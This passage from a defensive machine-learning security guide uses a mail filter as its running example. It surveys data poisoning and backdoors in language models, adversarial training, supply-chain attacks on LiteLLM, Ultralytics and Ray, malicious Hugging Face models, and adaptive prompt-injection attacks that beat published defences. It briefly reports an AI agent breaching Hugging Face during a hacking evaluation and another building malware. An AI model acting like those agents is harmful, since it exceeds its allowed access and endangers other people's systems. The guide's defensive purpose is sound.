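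The study used simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour, according to Anthropic, whose researchers took part in it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which a model's sensitivity to poison varied with its size and how far its training had progressed, so the figure of 250 isn't a universal constant.

Souly and colleagues also put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker would usually have to leave it on the web and hope that it ends up in a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds of this for comments posted on other people's web pages in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a large web archive. When they simulated adding poisoned comments to those pages, 71.9% of the comments survived conversion to plain text,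 and 5.5% of those survived filtering for language and quality. Together, these figures give a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

Nobody would do that by hand, but commenting software could. The true number may be higher, because some sites block bots in ways an archived page doesn't show.

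The poison also has to survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant or agent. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, and the evidence from other studies is mixed. Graf and colleagues used poison that made models favour one company over another, and clean later training removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied backdoors that make an AI agent run an attacker's command. These survived clean later training and worked more often in larger models. The results may differ because later training easily overwrites a general preference but rarely affects behaviour that appears only with a trigger. Both studies used small models, of at most 4 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues assumed that the poison had already reached the training data.

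The company collects every report, so the phisher attacking the mail filter doesn't have to get past a web crawler. But the filter is a classifier rather than a large language model, so the threshold of 250 may not apply to it.

### Checking labels

Suppose analysts relabel a random sample of 500 of the week's 20,000 reports. If 200 of the 20,000 belong to an attack, the sample will contain about five of them, and the chance that it contains none is below 1%. But if 10% of honest users' reports are wrong, the analysts will also find about 50 innocent errors, and they may not be able to tell these from the attack reports.

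Grouping reports by the message they concern is more effective. If 200 accounts mark near-identical messages as safe, an analyst can judge the whole group by reading one message. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the reports over many different messages, but each message then receives fewer false reports.

Label checks don't help against clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned examples are correctly labeled. A phisher could write harmless messages that look suspicious enough for the filter to quarantine, put the same odd phrase in all of them and truthfully mark them as safe. The filter might learn to associate the phrase with safe mail, and the phisher could then use the phrase in real phishing messages.

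### Why screening misses poison that looks normal

The NSA also recommends running anomaly detection before training to remove statistically unusual examples. This works against crude poisoning, such as thousands of copies of one message, but an attacker can evade it by making false or harmful examples look ordinary.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested screening on poison that opponents of AI actually distribute. A service called Poison Fountain generates plausible text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can serve to AI crawlers. The researchers collected 2,000 responses from it and checked 322 by hand. They found invented functions, faulty logic or other defects in 66.5% of the code samples. When they ran all the collected code through the filters associated with StarCoder2, an open model for programming, 93.6% of it passed, compared with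 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Among the hand-checked samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, so filtering had barely reduced the share of defective code.

Text filters removed more of the poison, mostly because it broke a rule that most words must contain a letter, not because of its errors. Genuine technical documentation breaks this rule even more often. The pipeline behind FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models, kept 13.0% of the poisoned text but only 0.3% of the genuine documentation.

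Zhang and colleagues showed that the filters fail, but they didn't train any models on the material that passed, so they didn't show that this particular poison does harm. They also found 564 distinct documents in a public web archive from three sites that serve generated text or code to crawlers, which shows that crawlers do collect such material.

Checking whether the content is correct would be better, but it is hard to automate. Six language models searched for the same defects, and their agreement with the human checkers ranged from poor to moderate.

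Suppose a screen for the mail filter wrongly flags 5% of honest reports, so that it discards 990 of the 19,800 received each week. If the attack is clumsy and the screen also flags 90% of the 200 false reports, it removes 180 of them, which may justify losing the honest ones. If the attacker imitates ordinary mail so well that the screen flags only 5% of the false reports, it removes 10 of them and still discards 990 honest ones.

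Those 990 won't be a random selection either. Reports of a new kind of phishing tend to look unusual, and they are the most useful for training the filter. The company could have analysts read the flagged reports instead of deleting them, if it has enough staff to read about 1,000 a week.

Timing is another clue that an attacker can remove. According to the NSA, abrupt changes are more likely to indicate an attack, and gradual ones are more likely to be natural. A patient attacker could start with ten false reports a week and slowly increase the number.

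### Limiting each account's influence

NSA says user feedback needs the same security as training data. For the mail filter, that includes limiting how much feedback any one user can contribute.

The 200 false reports are 0.02% of the whole training set and 1% of the user reports. Neither percentage measures how much damage they can do. If all 200 are about a new phishing campaign, they might be almost the only examples of it in the training set, and the filter would learn that the campaign is safe.

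A weekly limit on reports per account makes the attack more expensive. At the earlier price of $5 a month per mailbox, the attacker would need:

| Weekly limit per account | Accounts needed for 200 reports | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $5 |
| 20 | 10 | $50 |
| 5 | 40 | $200 |
| 1 | 200 | $1,000 |

A serious criminal group could afford even the last figure, and a phisher who has stolen the passwords to 40 mailboxes pays nothing for them. An additional limit on each customer would help against someone who rents all 40 through one business.

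Limits on reports per account also discard good data, mostly from frequent reporters such as customers' security staff. Suppose a limit of five removes 4,000 honest reports, while an attacker spreads 200 false ones across enough accounts to stay under it. The false reports then make up 1.25% of the remaining 16,000, up from 1%. The company could exempt accounts with a long record of accurate reports, but that gives attackers a reason to steal those accounts.

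### Measuring how much poison the pipeline withstands

A team can measure how its own pipeline would respond to poisoning. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) presents a method for doing so, named after an ancient king who supposedly took small doses of poison to build up immunity.

The audit uses an artificial backdoor. Engineers cover 5% of an input with a fixed pattern, give it a chosen label and add a few such examples to the training data. They train the model repeatedly, adding more of these examples each time. The "resistance point" is the share of poisoned data at which the backdoor reaches about half its maximum success rate. The researchers made this backdoor easier to learn than any realistic one so that the audit would give a cautious estimate. An attacker who could change 5% of an input could probably fool the model without poisoning it.

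The next step is to tune ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the amount of random noise in the labels. Engineers already search these settings for the most accurate model, and Mithridates extends the search to find settings that also make the artificial backdoor fail. This is possible because settings that keep a model from memorising oddities in its data also make it slower to learn a backdoor from a few examples.

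The table shows results before and after tuning. The last column multiplies the resistance point by the size of the training set.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Resistance point | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 |
| CelebA (faces) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 |
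| ImageNet (photos) | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 |
| RTE (pairs of texts) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 |

The mail filter's 200 false reports make up 0.02% of its data. That share is above CIFAR-10's resistance point before tuning and below it afterwards, and it is far below the resistance point for RTE, the only text task. But 200 is more poisoned examples than any of the five models could resist, even after tuning, and the result from Souly and colleagues suggests giving more weight to the number than to the share. However, none of these tasks is much like detecting phishing, and realistic backdoors need more poison. The four tested on CIFAR-10 had resistance points between 0.018% and 0.256% before tuning. The company would have to audit its own pipeline to get a useful answer.

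An audit and search take a fair amount of computing. The researchers trained 459 models in the two searches for each task. For CIFAR-10, each model took 8 to 10 minutes, or about 60 to 75 hours in total on a single graphics processor.

The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem for the mail filter. If tuning lowered its detection rate by 1.3 percentage points, the smallest loss in the table, the number of phishing messages it misses each day would rise from 100 to 230. Stronger protection reduces accuracy much more. On CIFAR-10, raising resistance about ninefold reduced accuracy by 15 points, and raising it about a hundredfold reduced accuracy by 42.

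Tuning also reduces accuracy most on rare types of data. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, the more resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. A mail filter that can't learn from 200 false reports may also fail to learn from 200 true reports of a new phishing campaign. Account limits and grouped label checks are therefore worth trying first, since they reduce poison without making the model slower to learn.

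### Keeping a trusted reference set and old versions

Some poison will probably still get through, so the team also needs data that users can't influence, such as 10,000 messages that analysts have labelled by hand and few people have permission to change. Each week the team could train one model with the user reports and one without, and compare them on this reference set. If the reports make the filter worse at recognising fake invoices, for example, the team can leave them out until someone has investigated.

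The reference set only detects damage to the types of mail it contains. It won't reveal a backdoor either, because the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. It also becomes outdated as phishing changes, so analysts have to keep adding new messages, for example from the test accounts whose mail they already label.

Keeping old versions of the training data helps the team recover from poisoning, though it doesn't prevent it. Each version should include the messages, the labels, the configuration and the provenance log. Suppose analysts discover in week 12 that 40 accounts have been submitting false reports since week 8. They can look up those accounts in the log, remove their reports from every version since then and retrain. If the company had kept only the last two weeks of data, it couldn't check what the accounts had done earlier.

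The company may not be able to keep everything forever, because customers can ask it to delete their mail. NSA accepts that even an append-only database may have to drop old material. The company could store only hashes, labels and account numbers in the permanent log, and leave out the message text. After deleting a customer's mail, it would still know which models had trained on it, but it could no longer reproduce those models exactly.

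## Training the model and securing the pipeline

Once the week's messages are ready, a training job turns them into a model file, and the pipeline tests the file, stores it and copies it to the mail servers. The team can train the filter to be harder to evade. It also has to protect the machines, software and files involved, because anyone who controls them can replace the filter with their own.

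### Adversarial training

An ordinary training job fits the model to messages as they arrived. In adversarial training, the job first alters each message in whatever way most misleads the current model, then trains on the altered version with the correct label. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues at MIT set out the goal as a formula in 2017:

> min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

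Here x is an input, y is its correct label and f_θ is the model with parameters θ. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. δ is the attacker's alteration, and ε is the limit on its size. The inner "max" is the highest loss the attacker can cause within that limit. E averages these losses over the training data, and the outer "min" means that training aims for the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

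Consider a much simplified mail filter that looks at two features of a message, each between 0 and 1: how urgent the wording is and how closely the message resembles the recipient's usual mail. The filter computes z = 3 × urgency − 2 × resemblance − 0.5, converts z to a score with the function 1/(1 + e^−z), and quarantines anything above 0.5. A phishing message with urgency 0.8 and resemblance 0.3 has z = 1.3 and scores 0.79. One training step on this message goes as follows:

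1. The job attacks the message. With ε = 0.2, it may change each feature by up to 0.2. The most harmful choice is to lower urgency to 0.6 and raise resemblance to 0.5, which brings z down to 0.3 and the score to 0.57.
2. The job computes the loss, which for a phishing message is −ln(score). It is 0.24 for the original and 0.55 for the altered version.
3. The job moves the filter's three numbers a little in the direction that reduces the loss on the altered version. With a learning rate of 0.5, they change from 3, −2 and −0.5 to about 3.13, −1.89 and −0.29.

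The altered message now scores 0.66, so a phisher would have to change it more to get it through. But the step also raises the score of a harmless message with urgency 0.4 and resemblance 0.4 from 0.48 to 0.55, which puts it in quarantine. Training on safe messages has the opposite effect, and after many steps the filter reaches a balance between the two.

For a neural network, no simple rule gives the worst alteration, so the job must search for it. It calculates which small change to the input would raise the loss fastest, makes that change, trims the result to stay within ε and repeats. This works for images because a pixel can get slightly brighter, but a word can't change by 0.01. For real email, the job might instead try swapping synonyms or adding harmless sentences, up to ten edits per message, and keep the version that scores lowest, though such a search can miss the worst version.

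### What adversarial training costs

The search makes training take roughly eight times as much computing with the settings Mądry's group used on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos. The group ran seven search steps per image, and each takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step. If the mail filter normally trains in three hours, it would need about 24. The company could fit that into a weekly schedule, but it could not meet its requirement to remove an attacker's reports and deploy a retrained model within 24 hours.

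Adversarial training also makes the model less accurate on unaltered inputs. In the MIT experiments, an ordinary network correctly classified 95.2% of clean photos but only 3.5% of attacked ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked photos to 45.8%, still less than half, and lowered accuracy on clean photos to 87.3%, more than doubling the error rate on them.

Suppose adversarial training cuts a reworded phishing message's chance of passing the mail filter from 1% to 0.25%. A phisher who keeps rewording a message then needs about 1,200 attempts instead of 300 for a 95% chance of success. If the training also lowers the filter's detection rate on ordinary phishing from 99% to 98.5%, and 10,000 such messages arrive each day, 50 more of them reach users daily. The training is then worthwhile only if enough of the phishing comes from attackers who would bother to probe the filter.

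The protection from adversarial training is also mostly limited to the kinds of attack the model was trained on. When the MIT group trained a network against an attack that takes a single large step, the network classified 95.1% of photos correctly under that attack and 0.0% under the multi-step attack. A mail filter trained on synonym swaps may do no better than before against a phisher who puts the text in a picture. The team therefore has to measure robustness with attacks the model wasn't trained on.

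For language models, the formula is harder to apply. An attacker can insert any text into an email or web page, so there is no obvious ε, and searching for the worst possible text can take a long time even for one prompt. Developers mostly collect attacks from human testers and other models instead, write the response they want to each one (ignoring a planted instruction, for example), and train the model on those pairs. Some researchers alter the vectors inside the model instead of the words, which makes the search much faster, but the altered vectors may not correspond to any real text.

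In 2024 researchers at OpenAI described training a model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and both priority over text from outside sources. This training makes prompt injection less likely to work. It doesn't create the separate channel for untrusted text that the NCSC says language models lack, so an unfamiliar attack may still succeed. Heavy training on attacks can also make models refuse harmless requests.

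### Why an MLOps platform concentrates risk

Adversarial training doesn't protect a model from someone who can log in and replace it. An MLOps platform lets a team prepare data and train, test and deploy models in one place, so a single login may give access to every stage.

Hawkins and Thompson, in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, describe how an attacker could steal models and datasets from Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. They work for X-Force Red, the IBM team that tests companies' defences by attacking them. In their examples, the attacker tricks a data scientist into approving a login, finds an access key in public code, or takes access tokens from an engineer's computer. The attacker can then list and download models or datasets through the platform's own API, without exploiting a software flaw in the platform.

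These are demonstrations, so they don't show how often criminals do this. They suggest that criminals would be hard to spot, since downloading a dataset is part of a data scientist's job. Hawkins and Thompson found a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms. They released a tool that automates the attacks so defenders can practise, though attackers can use it too.

At the mail company, a data scientist's login might give access to a million customer messages, their labels, the training settings and the model store. An intruder with that login could carry out the takeover listed at $5,000,000 in the company's risk table.

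### Least privilege and isolated builds

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access that its work requires. For the mail filter, the company could divide access like this:

| Who | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Training snapshots | An area for experiments |
| Training job | This week's snapshot and code | Candidate models |
| Test job | Candidate models and the test set | Test reports |
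| Release service | Candidate models and test reports | The model store |
| Mail server | The model store | Nothing in the pipeline |

An attacker with the data scientist's password can still steal the training messages, which is serious, but can't put a model on the mail servers. The company can also limit the theft, for example by letting data scientists work on the snapshots remotely without downloading them.

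The programs' credentials should expire quickly. If the training job receives a token that lasts for one run, a copy found in a log a month later is useless. Quick expiry helps less against an intruder who controls the engineer's computer, because the intruder can request another token.

The company should also run each training job on a fresh machine that can reach the data and packages it needs but not the rest of the network, and the pipeline should delete the machine afterwards. This isolation matters even for jobs that only process data. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other people. The attack began with a malicious dataset in the data-processing pipeline, according to *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (Mitchell, 2026). The agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face's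 *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI later said that its own unreleased models had caused the breach during a test of their hacking abilities (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026).

### Pinned dependencies

The training job runs software packages that other people wrote, and unless they are pinned, the build fetches the newest version of each. Pinning a package means specifying its exact version, ideally with its hash, so that the job stops if it receives anything else.

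In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM through its build pipeline. LiteLLM is a program that lets applications reach more than 100 language-model services in the same way. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the pipeline installed the newest version of Trivy, a security scanner, on every run without checking its hash. When attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, the pipeline ran it. The attackers obtained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM and put two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages.

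The number of malicious downloads is uncertain. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours and an average of 3.4 million downloads a day. At that rate, there would have been between 94,000 and 425,000 malicious downloads if every download had fetched the newest version. The true number is probably lower, since anyone who had pinned an older version kept getting that one.

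A pinned package keeps its known flaws until someone updates it. The company could update packages every week but refuse any version less than three days old unless it is an urgent security fix. That would have kept out both LiteLLM versions. But the delay relies on somebody else finding the malware within those three days, and an attacker could bypass it by disguising malware as an urgent fix.

Packages from well-known publishers can be compromised too. In November 2026, attackers hijacked the official package for Microsoft's Agent Framework and released two versions that steal logins within about half an hour, according to *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

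### Model files that run code

A model is mostly numbers, but some file formats can also hold code. Pickle, a common Python format, can run that code as soon as a program opens the file. Hawkins and Thompson cite an attack in which more than 100 models on Hugging Face contained a reverse shell, which connects to the attacker's computer and waits for commands. If the mail filter's team opened such a file on a training server, the attacker would control that server.

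Loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only arrays of numbers and a short description of them. A company can require safetensors for every model file and convert any pickle file on an isolated machine before using it.

Other files that come with a model can still be dangerous. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake language model that a new Hugging Face account published on 24 November 2026. The model's configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, which ran before the loading program read any weights, but only if the user had turned on a setting that trusts outside code. The team should leave that setting off. Five hours after publishing the first model, the same account published another malicious model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed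 no warning for it.

Such files seem to be rare. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face on 26 November found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the largest campaign, the attacker had hidden a Windows program after the last array of numbers, in a part of the file that loading software doesn't read. But the scan counted only models that were still online, and Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories from the fake-model campaign two days earlier. A malware scan also can't find a backdoor in the weights, because the harmful part is the numbers themselves.

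### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is an inventory of everything that went into an artefact. It lists the packages and their versions for ordinary software, but for the mail filter it should also list the data snapshot, the training code and settings, any model the team started from, and the tools the pipeline used.

The inventory is most useful when somebody discovers a bad component. On 11 May 2026, Aikido Security found malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including a package from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM (2026) told its users that its software neither installs nor imports the Mistral package. With a bill of materials for each model, the mail company could check all its models for the package with one search.

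A bill of materials doesn't block anything, and it helps only if it is complete. One that listed only the packages inside LiteLLM would have omitted Trivy, which ran during the build but wasn't part of the finished program.

### What a signature shows

Suppose the training job has produced this week's filter. It computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key that only the training job can use. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The job also signs a record of the data snapshot, code and settings it used. As the file moves towards the mail servers, the pipeline makes these checks:

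| Step | What the pipeline checks | What it knows if the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Training job to candidate area | The training job's signature and the file's hash | The company's training job produced this file, and nobody has changed it since |
| Candidate area to test job | The same signature and hash | The tests are measuring that file |
| Test job to model store | The test job's signature on a report that includes the hash | This exact file passed the tests |
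| Model store to mail server | The release service's signature, the hash and the version number | The release service approved this file, and it is the current version |

The test report includes the model file's hash, so someone who swaps the file after testing cannot reuse the report. Signatures on old models remain valid, so without the version number an attacker could reinstall last year's filter, which misses this year's phishing, and the mail server would accept it.

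A valid signature shows where the file came from and that it is intact, but not that the filter behaves well. As with signed data snapshots, the training job signs a poisoned model the same way it signs a clean one. A signature doesn't keep the model secret either. In one of OpenSSF's examples, an attacker with access to the servers copies a model file that nobody had encrypted or restricted access to.

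The OpenSSF guide proposes extending three of its projects from ordinary software to machine learning. Sigstore signs files and records the signatures in a public log. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades the record of how a file was built. Level 1 requires that the record exist, level 2 that the build service sign it, and level 3 that the service also keep builds from interfering with each other or reaching the signing key. Scorecard rates the security practices of open-source projects, such as pinning dependencies.

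OpenSSF assigns a security engineer to all nine of its life-cycle stages but a data scientist to only two. This is a good reason to automate signing and checking in the pipeline, so that data scientists don't have to remember to do them.

### Three attacks on machine-learning software

The ShadowRay campaign, which began in September 2023, targeted Ray, an open-source program that spreads machine-learning jobs over many computers. Ray's job interface required no login, so anyone who could reach it could run commands on the whole cluster without a stolen password or malware in a package. Ray's developer, Anyscale, regarded this as a design choice and told users to keep Ray inside a trusted network, but many left it open to the internet.

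The security company Oligo disclosed the campaign in March 2024. It found that attackers were using exposed clusters to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials, and that thousands of servers were open to the attack. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second wave, in which hijacked clusters attacked others automatically. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, though attackers had not necessarily got into them. Operators could have stopped both waves by closing the interface to outsiders or putting a login in front of it. Waiting for a patch would not have worked, since Anyscale didn't consider the missing login a flaw.

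In December 2024, an attacker compromised Ultralytics through its build system. Ultralytics publishes image-recognition software that people had downloaded around 60 million times. Outsiders can propose changes to its code on GitHub, and an automated program processes each proposal. The attacker put a command in the name of a proposal's branch, and the program inserted that name into a script and ran the script, which is the same kind of mistake as SQL injection. The command planted malicious code in a cache of build files that the release process also used.

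The next two releases contained a cryptocurrency miner, even though the public source code was clean. The first of them stayed online for about 12 hours. Days later the attacker published two more bad versions with an old publishing token that still worked. Separate caches for proposed changes and releases would have stopped the first two bad releases, and revoking the token would have stopped the later ones. Signature checks would not have caught the first two, because the project's real release process built them.

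The best-documented case of 2026 is the second attack on LiteLLM, in October. After the March attack, the company had introduced a new pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). It had also separated its release code from its other code and begun signing its container images (ready-to-run copies of the program), according to Park's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* ("LiteLLM v1.107.0 supply-chain attack", 2026).

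*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when someone at the company mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental system for AI agents. Staff quickly noticed and removed the file but didn't revoke the key. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token there. The agents only needed to propose code changes, but the token belonged to an owner of the company's whole GitHub account. Two-factor login didn't stop the attacker, because GitHub issues such tokens after the user has passed it.

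The attacker used the owner's token to steal tokens from two engineers, then tried to make the release pipeline fetch its code from a malicious repository. The company's approval rules blocked this, so the attacker used the owner's powers to switch the rules off. A release normally also needs approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office, but that week the company was letting any two engineers approve a release to get fixes out faster. The attacker had tokens for enough people to request the release and approve it.

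LiteLLM said the pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version on 21 October. Startup hooks ran the malware whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if nobody opened LiteLLM. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) also identifies these hooks as the means of stealing credentials. Park reports that the malware took cloud credentials, login keys and, where it could, every language-model key in LiteLLM's database. After the March attack, Trend Micro had warned that programs like LiteLLM are valuable targets because they hold so many keys in one place.

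The PyPI version was available for under two hours and the container images for somewhat longer. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but Park points out that this count includes automated copies, so it isn't the number of infected machines. People who had pinned an earlier version were safe, but those who had asked for the "latest" image got the malicious one.

Revoking the master key in May would have stopped this attack, as would giving the agents a token that could only propose changes. Requiring the physical device might not have stopped it, because the owner's token could have removed that rule, as Jensen and Wang acknowledge.

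In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with "keyless" signing, in which a service issues a short-lived certificate to the release process each time, so there is no long-term key to steal. Keyless signing wouldn't have prevented the October release, because the attacker controlled the release process and would have received a valid certificate.

The mail company has a similar weak point if one administrator can change the release rules and also approve a release. It could keep the final approval key on a device outside the platform and have the mail servers reject any model without that approval. An intruder with full control of the platform could then install a filter only by persuading the person holding the device to approve it. However, someone would have to be available with the device every week, and at short notice when a new phishing campaign calls for an urgent release.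 The company will be most tempted to relax the rule during these urgent releases.

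## Testing for adversarial weakness before release

This week's filter must pass its release gates, which are tests with fixed thresholds, before the release service can approve it. A gate for ordinary accuracy is fairly easy to write. For example, the filter must catch 98.5% of the phishing in the test set and quarantine no more than 0.1% of the harmless mail. A gate for attacks is harder to write because the result depends on who is attacking and how hard they try.

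### Choosing the attacker and the target

Testers start by specifying what the attacker can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box attackers, who can't inspect the model, into those who see its scores and those who see only its final answer. A phisher who uses a rented mailbox to test messages against a spam filter is in the second group, because he sees only whether each message arrives.

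Testers also have to set limits on the attacker's attempts, computing power and time. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others.

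Experts disagree about how strong an attacker to assume. Nasr and colleagues assume one with full knowledge of the defence and plenty of computing power. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in 24 hours. In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee advising the US Air Force found that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against systems with ordinary protections, but it also warned that attackers can practise on another model first.

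The mail company can test its filter against an attacker with a phisher's access and against one with full access to the model. The release gate should use the first test, since phishers attack the filter every day. The second test would show how much the filter's security depends on keeping the model secret. If 8% of attacks succeed with a phisher's access and 90% with full access, a stolen model file would be very damaging.

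Testers should attack the whole system as well as the model. The National Academies committee expected ordinary software and network weaknesses to matter more, in many cases, than attacks specific to AI. It recommended research on two scenarios for red teams, which play the attacker. In one, the attacker manipulates the system's inputs without breaking in, and in the other, the attacker breaks in before attacking the AI.

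For the mail filter, the first scenario means sending messages through a full copy of the mail server, with the same threshold and rules as the real one. The model may pass a malicious message that the server then blocks because of its attachment. If the server delivers unscored mail, a message that crashes the filter may get through.

Backdoors need a different kind of test, because nobody can try every possible trigger. The National Academies committee suggests that testers simulate a backdoor attack, make the model fail and check that the monitoring system detects the failure. This test can't show that the model has no other backdoor.

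### Deciding what counts as a success

An attack on the mail filter succeeds if the message arrives and still works as phishing. A program that rewrites messages until they pass may delete the link and the request for a password, so someone has to read the messages that get through. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, and they warn that automatic judges are unreliable because they are also models that attacks can fool.

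Strict definitions of a successful attack reduce this problem. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted text could make an AI agent use a particular tool. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent called exactly that tool with almost exactly the right details, which a program can check without judging intent. The mail company could similarly require that the delivered message still contain a working link to a test site, though a person would have to judge whether the wording could still fool anyone.

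### The mail filter's gate

Suppose each test attack is a phishing message that the attacker may send in up to eight versions, and the attack succeeds if any version gets through. The company sets the limit for the success rate at 10%. The testers run 500 attacks and 40 succeed, a rate of 8%.

The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because another 500 attacks of the same kind would give a slightly different count. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

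> (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of attacks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.08 and n = 500, the interval runs from about 5.9% to 10.7%. The 8% estimate is within the 10% limit, but the upper bound exceeds it.

The company should decide before the test whether the estimate or the upper bound has to meet the limit. The upper bound is safer, because a gate based on the estimate is easier to pass by luck when the test is small. If the gate used the estimate, a filter with a true rate of 12% would have about a 41% chance of passing a test of 25 attacks. The table shows how the interval narrows as the number of attacks grows, with the measured rate fixed at 8%.

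| Attacks | Successes | 95% interval | Upper bound within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 2.2% to 25.0% | No |
| 100 | 8 | 4.1% to 15.0% | No |
| 500 | 40 | 5.9% to 10.7% | No |
| 1,000 | 80 | 6.5% to 9.8% | Yes |

For the upper bound to stay within 10%, at most 36 of 500 attacks can succeed. The team could run 1,000 attacks instead, but it has to choose the number in advance. If it keeps adding attacks until the filter passes, the interval's stated confidence level no longer holds.

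A filter that passes this gate may still fail to stop a persistent phisher. If each version has a 1% chance of success, as assumed earlier, an attack with eight versions succeeds about 8% of the time, and one with 300 succeeds about 95% of the time. Limiting attempts in the test is useful only if a control in operation, such as a cap on messages from new senders, also limits real attackers.

Now suppose that the testers run 300 attacks and none succeed. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. (This calculation considers only the upper side. The same method applied to 40 successes in 500 gives an upper bound of 10.2%, so the filter would still fail.)

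A result of zero successful attacks may also mean that the attack didn't work properly. *RAISED* (2026) tested a defence for AI agents with an attack program that learns from its partial successes. The program had no partial successes against most combinations of model and defence, so it had nothing to learn from, and the paper doesn't count those runs as evidence of robustness. The mail company can check its own result by running the same attacks against an old or deliberately weakened filter. If they fail there too, the zero is little evidence that the new filter is robust.

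Both intervals apply only to attacks like those in the sample. Suppose the 500 attacks consist of 50 examples of each of ten techniques, and all 40 successes come from one technique. The average success rate is 8%, but a phisher who finds that technique succeeds 80% of the time. The company should therefore also set a limit on the success rate of each technique, and test enough examples of each to measure that rate.

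The same calculation applies to the requirement for resisting poisoning, which allows at most 20 of 1,000 test messages past the retrained filter. If exactly 20 got through, the upper bound on the rate would be about 3.1%, so a company that wants to be confident of a rate below 2% should allow only 11. Even then, all 1,000 messages test the same retrained filter, so the engineers would have to repeat the simulated attack with different false reports to find out how much the result varies.

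### Why fixed attack suites mislead

A fixed suite is a set of attacks that testers write once and run against every new model. It takes little effort to run and lets testers easily compare this week's filter with last week's. But real attackers can see how a defence responds and change their approach. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it targets.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models with adaptive attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers used programs that propose attacks, test each one and improve on the best, and they held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one defence trained on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed suite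 of attacks to 96% with adaptive attacks.

Four of the 12 defences were detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe, so they are the most similar to the mail filter. The attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. However, the attacking program had access to each detector's confidence score, and a phisher can't see the mail filter's. Nasr and colleagues also say detectors are still useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

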